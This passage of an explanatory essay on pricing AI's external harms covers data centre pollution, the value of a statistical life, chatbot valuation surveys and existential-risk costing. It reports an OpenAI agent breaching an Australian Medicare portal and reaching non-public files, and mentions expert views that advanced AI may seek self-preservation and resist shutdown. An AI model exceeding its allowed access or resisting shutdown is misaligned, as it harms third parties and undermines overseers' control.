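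The right tax rate depends on the harm per megawatt-hour, so even a small share of a large harm can justify a substantial tax. Muller puts the average commercial price of electricity in 2025 at $134 per megawatt-hour. A tax equal to the harm from air pollution would raise that price by 14% on one paper's estimate and 28% on the other's.

Neither total is for AI alone. Muller attributes a quarter of the damage to cryptocurrency mining and, provisionally, 15% to AI. That share comes to $3.7 billion a year, mostly from greenhouse gases.

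Both papers also assign each data centre an average share of its region's emissions, whereas a tax should reflect the harm from one more megawatt-hour. That harm varies greatly from place to place. Han and colleagues simulated moving one technology company's computing between its 13 American locations, which cut the estimated health cost from $393 million to $290 million a year without reducing the total amount of computing. A single national price would give the company no reason to make those moves.

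### One data centre's turbines

Researchers can check more of the chain at a single site. Colossus 2, a data centre owned by the AI company SpaceXAI, gets power from a fleet of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, next to the Tennessee border. Mississippi treats the turbines as temporary, so they don't need the permits an ordinary power plant needs. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to show that nitrogen dioxide over the area rose by about half as the fleet grew. They estimated from the number and type of turbines that the fleet emits about 1,900 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

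The main model estimates the harm at 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at $49 million. A second air-quality model gives 6.0 deaths, and a newer mortality study gives 8.5. All three figures leave out childhood asthma, ozone and the particles the turbines emit directly, so the true harm is probably higher.

In *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes*, the Federation of American Scientists puts the damage from turbines at another data centre, in nearby Memphis, at $160 million a year. It says the turbines could emit up to 2,000 tons, which makes the damage per ton about three times as high as in the other estimate. The two estimates may cover different health effects, but a tax authority choosing a rate per ton would still face a threefold range.

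For some decisions, which years and people are counted matters more than the choice of model. A catalyst in the exhaust could remove about 90% of the nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that, on a new turbine, the catalyst would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, but only 18% of its cost over a single year. More than 80% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, so if the state counted only its own residents, the damage prevented over 30 years would be worth less than 30% of the cost.

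In January 2026, the EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on deaths from air pollution when it issued new national standards for gas turbines, which set looser limits for temporary turbines. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that the agency's analysis included only six lines on the uncertainty in industry's costs.

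### What a small risk is worth

Each of these totals depends on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which the Polish survey about heart drugs also measured. Qiang and colleagues' figures imply a VSL of about $11 million. Most evidence for such numbers comes from wages. Suppose two factory jobs are identical except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Each year, 10,000 workers receive an extra $10 million for a risk that will kill one of them, so the VSL is $10 million.

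Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical models to separate the effect of risk from the effects of factors such as education, age and industry. The results are sensitive to how they do this. *Revisiting EPA's VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023) describes an EPA-commissioned test of 80 versions of such a model. Riskier jobs paid significantly more in only 30 of them. In another study, controlling for industry and occupation cut the estimated VSL by about 60%.

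The EPA's standard value of a statistical life was $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, and the agency has since adjusted it for inflation and, at times, for rising incomes. It comes from 26 estimates, 21 from wage studies and five from contingent valuation surveys (EPA, 2017). Air pollution prices that use this value therefore rest partly on what people told interviewers in studies from 1991 or earlier, even if nobody was asked about air pollution.

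Without the five survey estimates, the remaining evidence would match the harm poorly. More than 90% of Americans who die in accidents at work are men, according to Cropper and colleagues, while about three-quarters of the deaths that cleaner air prevents are among people aged 65 or over, most of whom have retired. A survey can ask retired people about heart disease, but their answers may not vary enough with the size of the risk. If people would pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the VSL is $5 million, but if they would pay the same amount to avoid twice that risk, it is $2.5 million.

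Other behaviour implies different values. When some states raised the speed limit on rural motorways from 55 to 65 miles an hour in the late 1980s, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. If an hour is worth $20, the time saved was worth $2.5 million per death. This can be read as the amount people accepted in exchange for the risk, although legislators chose the limit and drivers may not have known the risk.

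In 2016, the EPA tried to base its value of a statistical life on 18 newer studies, but its scientific advisers asked for substantial revisions and the agency never adopted the new figure, according to *Value of statistical life*, a review of earlier reviews. Cropper and colleagues think the research is now good enough to replace the old value.

An error in the VSL doesn't always change the decision. If Qiang and colleagues' other inputs are right, the catalyst's benefits would exceed its costs over 30 years at any VSL above about $7.5 million, but not at the $2.5 million estimated from the speed limits. The VSL applies only to small risks spread over many people. It doesn't show what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death, and using it for human extinction raises further problems.

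### Higher bills and lost wages

Electricity bills are already in dollars, so the hard part is estimating what they would have been without data centres. Faivre and Cen cite reports that prices have risen by 267% in five years, but a comparison over time also includes the effects of fuel costs and inflation.

A better method is to recalculate market prices without data centres. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power companies to keep enough capacity available. In 2025, its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated one auction without existing and forecast data centres and concluded that their demand had added $9.3 billion to the cost of a year's capacity. This is useful evidence of what other customers are paying, but it would be a poor basis for a corrective tax because much of the money was a transfer to the owners of existing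 power plants.

Lost wages raise the same issue. Suppose AI lowers the price of translation from $50 to $40 a page. A translator who does 1,000 pages a year loses $10,000, and the translator's customers save the same amount. The translator's loss may be a good reason for the government to help, but society as a whole has lost nothing. A tax equal to the lost wages would not account for the customers' savings.

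Society does lose if the translator then spends six months looking for work, because it goes without what the translator could have produced in that time. Part of that loss falls on the government, which collects less tax and may pay unemployment benefit. Faivre and Cen therefore say that replacing workers is not itself an externality but can cause externalities if it happens on a large scale. AI may reduce the value of the same skills in many occupations at once, which leaves people who lose their jobs with fewer other jobs they could take.

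Faivre and Cen also cite Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that firms ignore the effect of their layoffs on consumer spending, which other firms depend on. This would justify a tax on automation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The translator's customers can spend the $10,000 they save, so total spending falls only to the extent that they spend less of it than the translator would have.

Pricing the external part of lost wages would require knowing how long people stay out of work because of AI and what they would otherwise have produced. Total lost earnings are easier to estimate, but they don't measure the external part.

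### Settlements, bankruptcies and premiums

Court cases sometimes put a price on harms that markets haven't priced. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers who accused it of downloading pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (The Rio Times, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). It comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

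The $3,000 is a figure the two sides negotiated within the range American copyright law allows, not an estimate of what each author lost. Courts can award between $750 and $30,000 per work without proof of any loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For half a million books, the total could be anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. If the harm was one lost sale of a $20 book, $3,000 is 150 times that loss.

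The settlement also excludes the harm many authors fear most, that AI trained on their books will take their readers. The court had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, so Anthropic owed nothing for it. Dividing $1.5 billion by the number of books therefore gives a price for piracy, which shouldn't be used as a price for training.

Even when an award is accurate, plaintiffs can collect only what the defendant can pay. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026) reported that the company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December, the company said that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform.

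Suppose a company with $32 million in assets owes its victims $100 million. They can collect at most $32 million, and less if other creditors have a prior claim, so measuring the harm by the payments would miss at least $68 million of it. The limit also weakens the company's incentive to prevent the harm. A $50 million safety programme that was certain to prevent it would be worth the cost to society, but the owners would rather risk losing $32 million than spend $50 million.

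Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer's money would be available as well. An insurer that expected a 1% chance of a $10 million claim would charge at least $100,000 a year, so the company would face a price for the risk before anyone was hurt. But insurers set car premiums using records of millions of crashes, and they have few such records for AI. One fault in a widely used model could also lead thousands of customers to claim at once.

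Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Others have begun selling specialist cover. Armilla's policies, available through Lloyd's of London, pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. Premiums for this cover are a useful price for the losses caused by faulty chatbots, but only for losses the policy covers, up to its limit. A policy that pays at most $5 million has the same premium whether the worst possible loss is $10 million or $10 billion.

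### The breach of an Australian health portal

A single incident can involve both countable and uncountable harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with data on Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government didn't learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

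The Australian government was not a party to whatever task the agent was doing, so its costs are an externality in the economist's sense as well as a side effect in the AI researcher's. Some of them would appear in ordinary accounts:

| Cost | Could an accountant count it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the breach | Yes, from timesheets and invoices | The total depends on how thorough the government is |
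| Checking the three other systems | Yes | The checks cost money even if they find nothing |
| Repairing the portal | Partly | Some of the work fixes weaknesses that were already there |
| Misuse of the non-public files | Only if it happens and someone traces it | It could happen years later |
| Three months without a warning | No | Nobody knows what officials would have done with the time |
| Lower public trust in government data systems | No | Only a survey could put a value on it |
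| Fear that agents will do worse next time | No | It concerns a risk, and no loss has occurred yet |

Suppose the investigation, checks and repairs took 5,000 hours at A$100 an hour. The countable cost would be A$500,000, but that figure partly reflects how thorough the government was. For the same breach, a government that did nothing would record a cost of zero, and a nervous one might spend A$5 million. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that officials in Canberra were worried, and worried officials are likely to order more checks.

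Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to a later Information Age article, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Both judgements can be right if most of the harm is in the lower half of the table. A bill for A$500,000 would repay the government's expenses but not cover what angered the prime minister. It would also give OpenAI little reason to report the next breach sooner, because a three-month delay in reporting adds almost nothing to those expenses.

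## What have surveys and experiments about AI itself found?

Only a survey could put a value on the fear and lost trust that followed the Medicare breach. So far, the most detailed monetary values from surveys about AI are for what people gain from it. Fewer studies cover what people lose, and several of those measure opinions without asking about money.

### The price of a month without chatbots

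Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users of tools such as ChatGPT and Claude whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and answered yes or no. The question measures willingness to accept (WTA), a measure suited to things people already have.

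The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers and took the mean as the area under the curve of refusals up to $500. They ran the survey in July 2025 and again in March 2026, and multiplied the mean by twelve months and the number of users. The last row below does the same with the median:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
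| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Yearly total from the mean | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Yearly total from the median | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The mean is the right basis for a total, but it depends heavily on people whose lowest acceptable payment the survey didn't establish. In 2026, 12% refused even $500. If they are counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the mean, or nearly half. If they would all accept no less than $2,000, the mean would be about $305 and the total about $420 billion. If half of them had refused without thinking and would accept $50, the mean would fall to about $98.

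Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users gain far more from chatbots than the companies earn, since worldwide consumer revenue was about $14 billion. That conclusion depends on using the mean to calculate users' total gain, because the median gives a total about equal to revenue.

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up. The researchers argue that any resulting bias probably affected both years alike, so the change is more informative than the level. But the size of the change depends on which average is used, since the mean rose by 27% while the median more than tripled. The direction of the bias is unclear too, because in Lee's Facebook experiment people asked for three times as much when the offer was real. The survey also had no scope test, such as comparing the values people put on a week and a month without chatbots.

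*LifeVal* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle everyday consumer tasks, includes a different check. People said what they would pay for AI help with various activities, and the researchers compared the ranking with household spending, wages in matching occupations and how people feel during each activity. For legal services, for example, they used spending on legal fees and lawyers' pay. The match was moderate, with these measures accounting for about 40% of the variation (an R² of about 0.4). The researchers take the rest as a sign that willingness to pay captures something these measures don't, but careless answers would produce the same gap.

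### What people say about AI and what they do

People's complaints about AI can be a poor guide to what they would give up to avoid it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it as the other readers did and offered as much money and work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

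However, the experiment covers only a reader's own enjoyment. Someone who fears that AI will put novelists out of work may still want to know how a story ends, and the amount they pay to find out doesn't measure that fear.

The privacy experiment by Erlei and colleagues found a similar gap. People whose data might leak reported feeling much more betrayed by a leak than the control group did by a random surcharge that cost the same. Yet the threat of a leak deterred people from using the AI shopping assistant only when the odds were vague. When the odds were known, using the assistant paid 35 coins instead of 20 but carried an expected loss of 9, so anyone who declined gave up 6 coins on average, or 12 cents. The control group declined just as often, so none of that 12 cents can be counted as the value people placed on privacy.

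With vague odds, the assistant's expected advantage was anywhere from nothing to 12 coins. Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds let people assume the worst, and that a feeling of betrayal could then determine their decision. Good survey practice is to describe a risk exactly, but people rarely know the odds in ordinary life, so a survey that states them may underestimate the value people place on privacy there.

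### Harms that users impose on one another

A product can harm people even when they would demand a high price to give it up. A student may want $50 to leave an app only because everyone else is on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to separate the value of using an app from the harm of being left out.

In 2023, they asked American college students about switching off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students first considered switching off alone, then switching off when the researchers had offered other participating students money to do the same. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to receive, for the researchers to switch off every participating student's account, including their own. On average, users answered:

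| Accounts switched off | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student's own, after others receive offers too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Every participating student's | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The researchers gave students a reason to answer truthfully. A computer would draw an offer for one randomly chosen student, who would receive it only if they had said they would accept less. Exaggerating couldn't raise the payment, but it could make the student miss a good offer. In the last question, the researchers promised to pay the other students whatever they required, so nobody had to worry about leaving them worse off.

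The first and last answers together give a price for being left out. Let the student's well-being be zero if nobody uses TikTok:

well-being using it with others − well-being abstaining alone = $55

well-being using it with others = −$24

By these figures, the average user would be $79 ($24 + $55) worse off as the only student without TikTok than if all the students went without it. Researchers who asked only the first question would record the $55 as a benefit of the app.

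Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that 83% of TikTok's non-users would pay to have it switched off for everyone. Including non-users raises the average amount people would pay from $24 to $43.

The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or seeing their friends on their phones. Students put a positive value on everyone keeping the map apps, so a general dislike of phone apps can't explain the results.

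The last question was less realistic than the first. The researchers would switch off everyone's accounts only if they recruited more than two-thirds of a university's students, but the survey company's panel covered about 7% of undergraduates at the average college. Instagram users still put the chance of a switch-off at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations. Self-selection is a larger problem. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who declined. Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together.

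The experiment measured the value of switching off a whole network, so the $79 isn't a tax rate. A tax would have to reflect the net effect of one extra user, who makes the app more useful to its other users but makes abstaining harder for everyone else. Bursztyn and colleagues think some tax would be better than none for the students they studied, but they don't propose a rate.

### Parents and AI homework help

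Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) applied part of this design to AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. They asked about 2,000 parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. The parents answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. The researchers would use the answer for the case closest to the true figure, and a random draw decided whether a parent received the subscription or a sum of money.

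Parents offered $1.83 more for the subscription for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. Their offers rose by about $11, or more than 60%, as that use went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower on a later test without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but offered about as much for the subscription. Of these parents, 57% would prefer that no student use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

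A parent's offer measures only the difference between a child who uses AI and one who doesn't, so the $11 is not the price of the harm that AI users do to their classmates. That difference can grow because AI becomes more useful when others have it or because going without it becomes worse. Follow-up experiments found no clear sign that parents thought better of AI when more teenagers used it, which favours the second explanation. But the experiments don't show how much worse off a child without AI is when classmates use it than when nobody at the school does.

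The studies have not put a monetary value on the ban. A school could do this by offering to keep AI out of one year group for a term and asking parents how much they would pay for that, or how much they would need to be paid to accept it. This could also work in other groups that can agree to stop using AI together, such as a university course or an office. It wouldn't work for misinformation or other harms that spread across a whole country.

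The $124.50 for a month without chatbots has the same weakness as the $55 for TikTok, because it assumes everyone else keeps the tools. An office worker might want $100 to go without a chatbot while colleagues use theirs, yet prefer an office with no chatbots. Part of the $172 billion may be compensation for falling behind others, so an analyst can't find AI's net benefit just by subtracting other harms from it.

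### Support for safety is not a value

Much research on attitudes to AI does not include a price. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed pairs of proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

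The format resembles a choice experiment, but none of the features was a cost, so the answers can't be converted into money. Someone who would pay $5 a year for safer AI and someone who would pay $5,000 would both choose the safety proposal. Adding a yearly cost per household would produce a monetary value, but it would be hard to use because "safety" doesn't specify which harms would fall or by how much.

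Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a poll that ranked specific concerns. About 40% of respondents supported data centres in their area and 32% opposed them. Worries about a community's quality of life mattered about twice as much as worries about electricity. This suggests that people may mind harms without a market price most, but the poll doesn't give those harms a monetary value. A household that would pay $27 to avoid a $27 rise in its electricity bill would not necessarily pay $54 to protect its quality of life.

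### Asking for a price on data centres

Two projects from 2026 did ask people about money. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia asked more than 3,200 American adults how much money they would want in return for supporting data centres. These amounts don't measure harm, because a resident who would never hear a data centre's fans can still ask for $1,000, and one who is kept awake by them may refuse any sum.

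In another of the institute's experiments, people judged landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants on their own pros and cons, but judged a proposed data centre by their opinion of the whole AI industry. If the price they put on a data centre's harms includes their dislike of AI in general, adding up surveys from ten towns would count the same dislike ten times.

*Public acceptance of data centers in South Korea* (Yang and Woo, 2026) describes a nationwide survey of about 1,000 people that is closer to a full valuation. The survey combines contingent valuation with a choice experiment to estimate how much compensation residents would want, and also examines benefits such as district heating and libraries. The conference abstract reports no amounts.

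The survey also covers fears about invisible risks such as electromagnetic fields. If residents want $50 in compensation for a risk that turns out not to exist, their worry is still real, but a tax on noise or emissions wouldn't reduce it. An analyst would need to know how much of the $50 was for each concern.

### When a chatbot answers the survey

Both the chatbot survey and the experiment with parents recruited people through Prolific, an online research platform. People answering at home can have an AI answer for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Prolific's tools for detecting bots and AI-written answers, and removed people who answered exceptionally fast. They also included an invented AI tool in a list of real ones, and nobody claimed to have used it. In one question they told respondents to select "Never", and fewer than 0.3% failed to do so.

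Those last two checks catch careless people. A capable chatbot can follow a simple instruction, so a pass rate of 99.7% isn't evidence that people wrote the answers.

A few chatbot answers could noticeably change an average. Suppose 5% of the 2026 answers came from chatbots that refused every offer. Each would count as $500, so the mean among real users would be about $105 instead of $124.50, and the yearly total would be $27 billion lower. If the chatbots instead answered at random, the mean among real users would be about $118.

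Answers written by chatbots could also make a poor survey look good. If a chatbot's answers always vary with the size of the harm, the survey could pass a scope test that it would have failed with only human respondents.

### A better survey of an AI harm

A credible survey would start with a harm that people can picture. Suppose AI assistants that rearrange their users' appointments sometimes cancel other people's by mistake, affecting 6 in every 100 households a year. A proposed rule would cut that to 3 by making assistants check with the other person first. Each household would be told a randomly chosen yearly charge that the rule would add to its phone bill, and would then vote once on the rule.

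In a scope test, one group would vote on cutting the number to 5 and another on cutting it to 0. In an adding-up test, a further group would hear that the cut to 3 was already going ahead, and would vote on preventing the remaining cancellations.

Many people would feel they already have a right to keep their appointments, so one group would vote on whether to accept a rebate for going without the rule. Another group would be given a range of odds instead of an exact figure. To check the answers against real payments, a phone company could offer the protection to some of its customers as a group and let them decide in a binding vote whether to pay for it.

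The researchers would recruit households from a list of addresses and interview them in person, which would make it hard for people to have a chatbot answer for them. They would report the average alongside how many people refused to name a price and why. With six groups, four possible charges and 100 households per charge in each group, they would need 2,400 interviews, more than twice as many as Alaska's team conducted after the Exxon Valdez spill.

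## Can a risk of catastrophe be priced?

Economists have mostly priced AI catastrophe without surveys, because nobody can check survey answers about extinction by selling the protection to some households. Instead, they take the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is estimated from small risks such as accidents at work, and apply it to a much larger risk.

### A year's income to avoid a 1% risk

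Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade or two. American agencies use a VSL of about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but it protects decades of remaining life. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

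Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that people will bear large costs to avoid death, but Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. Since money might remove only part of it, Jones builds a model in which a typical person with income *y* chooses how much, *x*, to spend on safety. The person maximises:

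*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

The first term is well-being from whatever income is left. The second is the value of the person's future life, *V*, reduced by a discount factor *β* and multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. The risk of extinction, *δ*(*x*), falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar removes less of it:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀ × exp(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* is how effective the money is. Jones runs the model with one set of baseline values, then 10 million times with values drawn at random:

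| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline case, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across the simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing is best in 33%. These figures leave out future generations. If people also care about a future population as large as today's, the average rises to 18.4%.

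### What the money would buy

The baseline result fails the simple test that Jones begins with. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 per person at Jones's figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times as valuable relative to its cost as it should. With both in the same units, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%.

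That correction undermines the percentages but not the $100,000. It also shows how much depends on the third row of the table. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. If spending 1% of a year's GDP achieved the same reduction, each person would pay about $850 for a benefit worth $25,000. No experiment or historical record shows which assumption is more accurate.

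Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, expect that spending $400 billion would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is more than twenty times the reduction Jones's baseline gives for the same money, although their figure covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They defend this estimate by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This is a reasonable way to explain a guess, but it gives no evidence that the guess is right.

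### From small risks to large ones

A 1% risk is about a hundred times as large as the risks behind most VSL estimates, and nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over the rest of their life, and their well-being from spending *w* million dollars is 3 − 1/*w*. The curve has the same shape as the one in Jones's model, death counts as zero, and the 3 gives this person a VSL of $10 million for tiny risks. The most they would pay to remove a risk *p* solves:

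*u*(2 − WTP) = (1 − *p*) × *u*(2)

| Risk of death | $10 million × risk | Most this person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,950 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,200 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.43 million |

For a 1% risk, the shortcut gives a figure only about 5% too high, provided the person can spread the payment over a lifetime. For a 10% risk, the figure is 50% too high. The limit on income is therefore a weak objection to Jones's $100,000 but a serious one to any figure based on a risk of 10% or more.

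Death in a catastrophe may not be comparable to death in an ordinary accident. Workers who accept dangerous jobs for higher pay expect their family, friends and country to survive an accident, so the VSL leaves out the loss of all of them in an extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue that death in a catastrophe may deserve a higher value than death on the road, as the EPA and the British Treasury have each recommended for death from cancer. Nobody has measured how much higher the value for a catastrophe should be.

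### The price depends on whom you ask

The calculation multiplies the VSL by a probability, so people who disagree about the probability will disagree about the price by the same factor. A risk of 0.1% gives $10,000 per person, and a risk of 10% gives $1 million before adjusting for income.

Informed people disagree by even more than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through their differences. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%. Those probabilities would give prices of $2 million and $12,000. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median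 answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so using the mean instead of the median would more than triple the price.

That survey asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", an outcome people might survive, so its 5% is not a risk of death. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Their median estimate for such an event by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of people, an average person's risk of dying in it would be 0.2% or 1%, worth $20,000 or $100,000 respectively. An analyst who treated the 10% as a risk of death would get $1 million.

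Some of the disagreement comes from different pictures of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a tool that people can switch off, while others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the least about safety research. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid being shut down. Better knowledge might make sceptics more worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only a tenth of those Field contacted replied.

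Forecasters in the 2026 study also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Past accuracy hasn't settled who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared specialists with superforecasters on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well.

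### Asking the public about extinction

Surveys are weakest here, because respondents have no experience of the harm, the numbers are extreme and nobody would be left to compensate.

Even the format of the question can change the answer enormously. In a survey linked to the same tournament, the median college graduate put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. Researchers later showed people from the same sample some example odds, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million. At a VSL of $10 million, the first answer implies a price of $200,000 per person and the second 33 cents. The examples may have lowered the second answer, but the percentage scale may equally have raised the first.

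*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) came closest to asking for an amount of money. The median answer among 185 Americans was that the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction from all causes. For someone earning $50,000, that share would be $5,500 a year, close to Jones's $5,000. But the match means little, because respondents weren't offering to pay the money themselves.

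In the same sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 people ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Its rankings were more spread out than random rankings would have been, so many people probably put it near the top and many near the bottom. As in surveys of lakes and rescue services, people rate a cause as more important when they are asked about it alone.

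Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among people who had first considered a threat to a city of one million. Yet this group gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare than other participants did. A price based on the probabilities people state in surveys would therefore assume a link between beliefs and priorities that did not appear in the experiment.

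Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) made the most direct comparison of extinction with a lesser disaster in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then asked people who had ranked these in that order, from best to worst, whether the greater difference in badness was between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States chose the difference between 80% and everyone dying.

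That majority view agrees with the VSL, which makes the first gap four times as large because it involves four times as many deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the comparison, thought the second gap was greater because only extinction ends humanity's future. When people read that survivors could rebuild and go on to a long future, the share choosing the second gap rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. When they read that this future would also be extremely good, it rose to 77% and 67%. A survey team would have to decide whether to mention the future, and either choice would affect the price.

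### Deciding without an exact price

Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", though Jones doesn't claim to have an exact figure. A wide range of estimates can support that conclusion if even its low end is well above current spending.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows that spending to prevent a catastrophe can be worthwhile even if it has a very small chance of succeeding. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which gives each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Those lives are worth $646 billion at $7 million each, the lowest official value they consider, discounted at 7% a year for ten years. They allow up to $10 billion of their $400 billion for AI safety and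 governance. At the same values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

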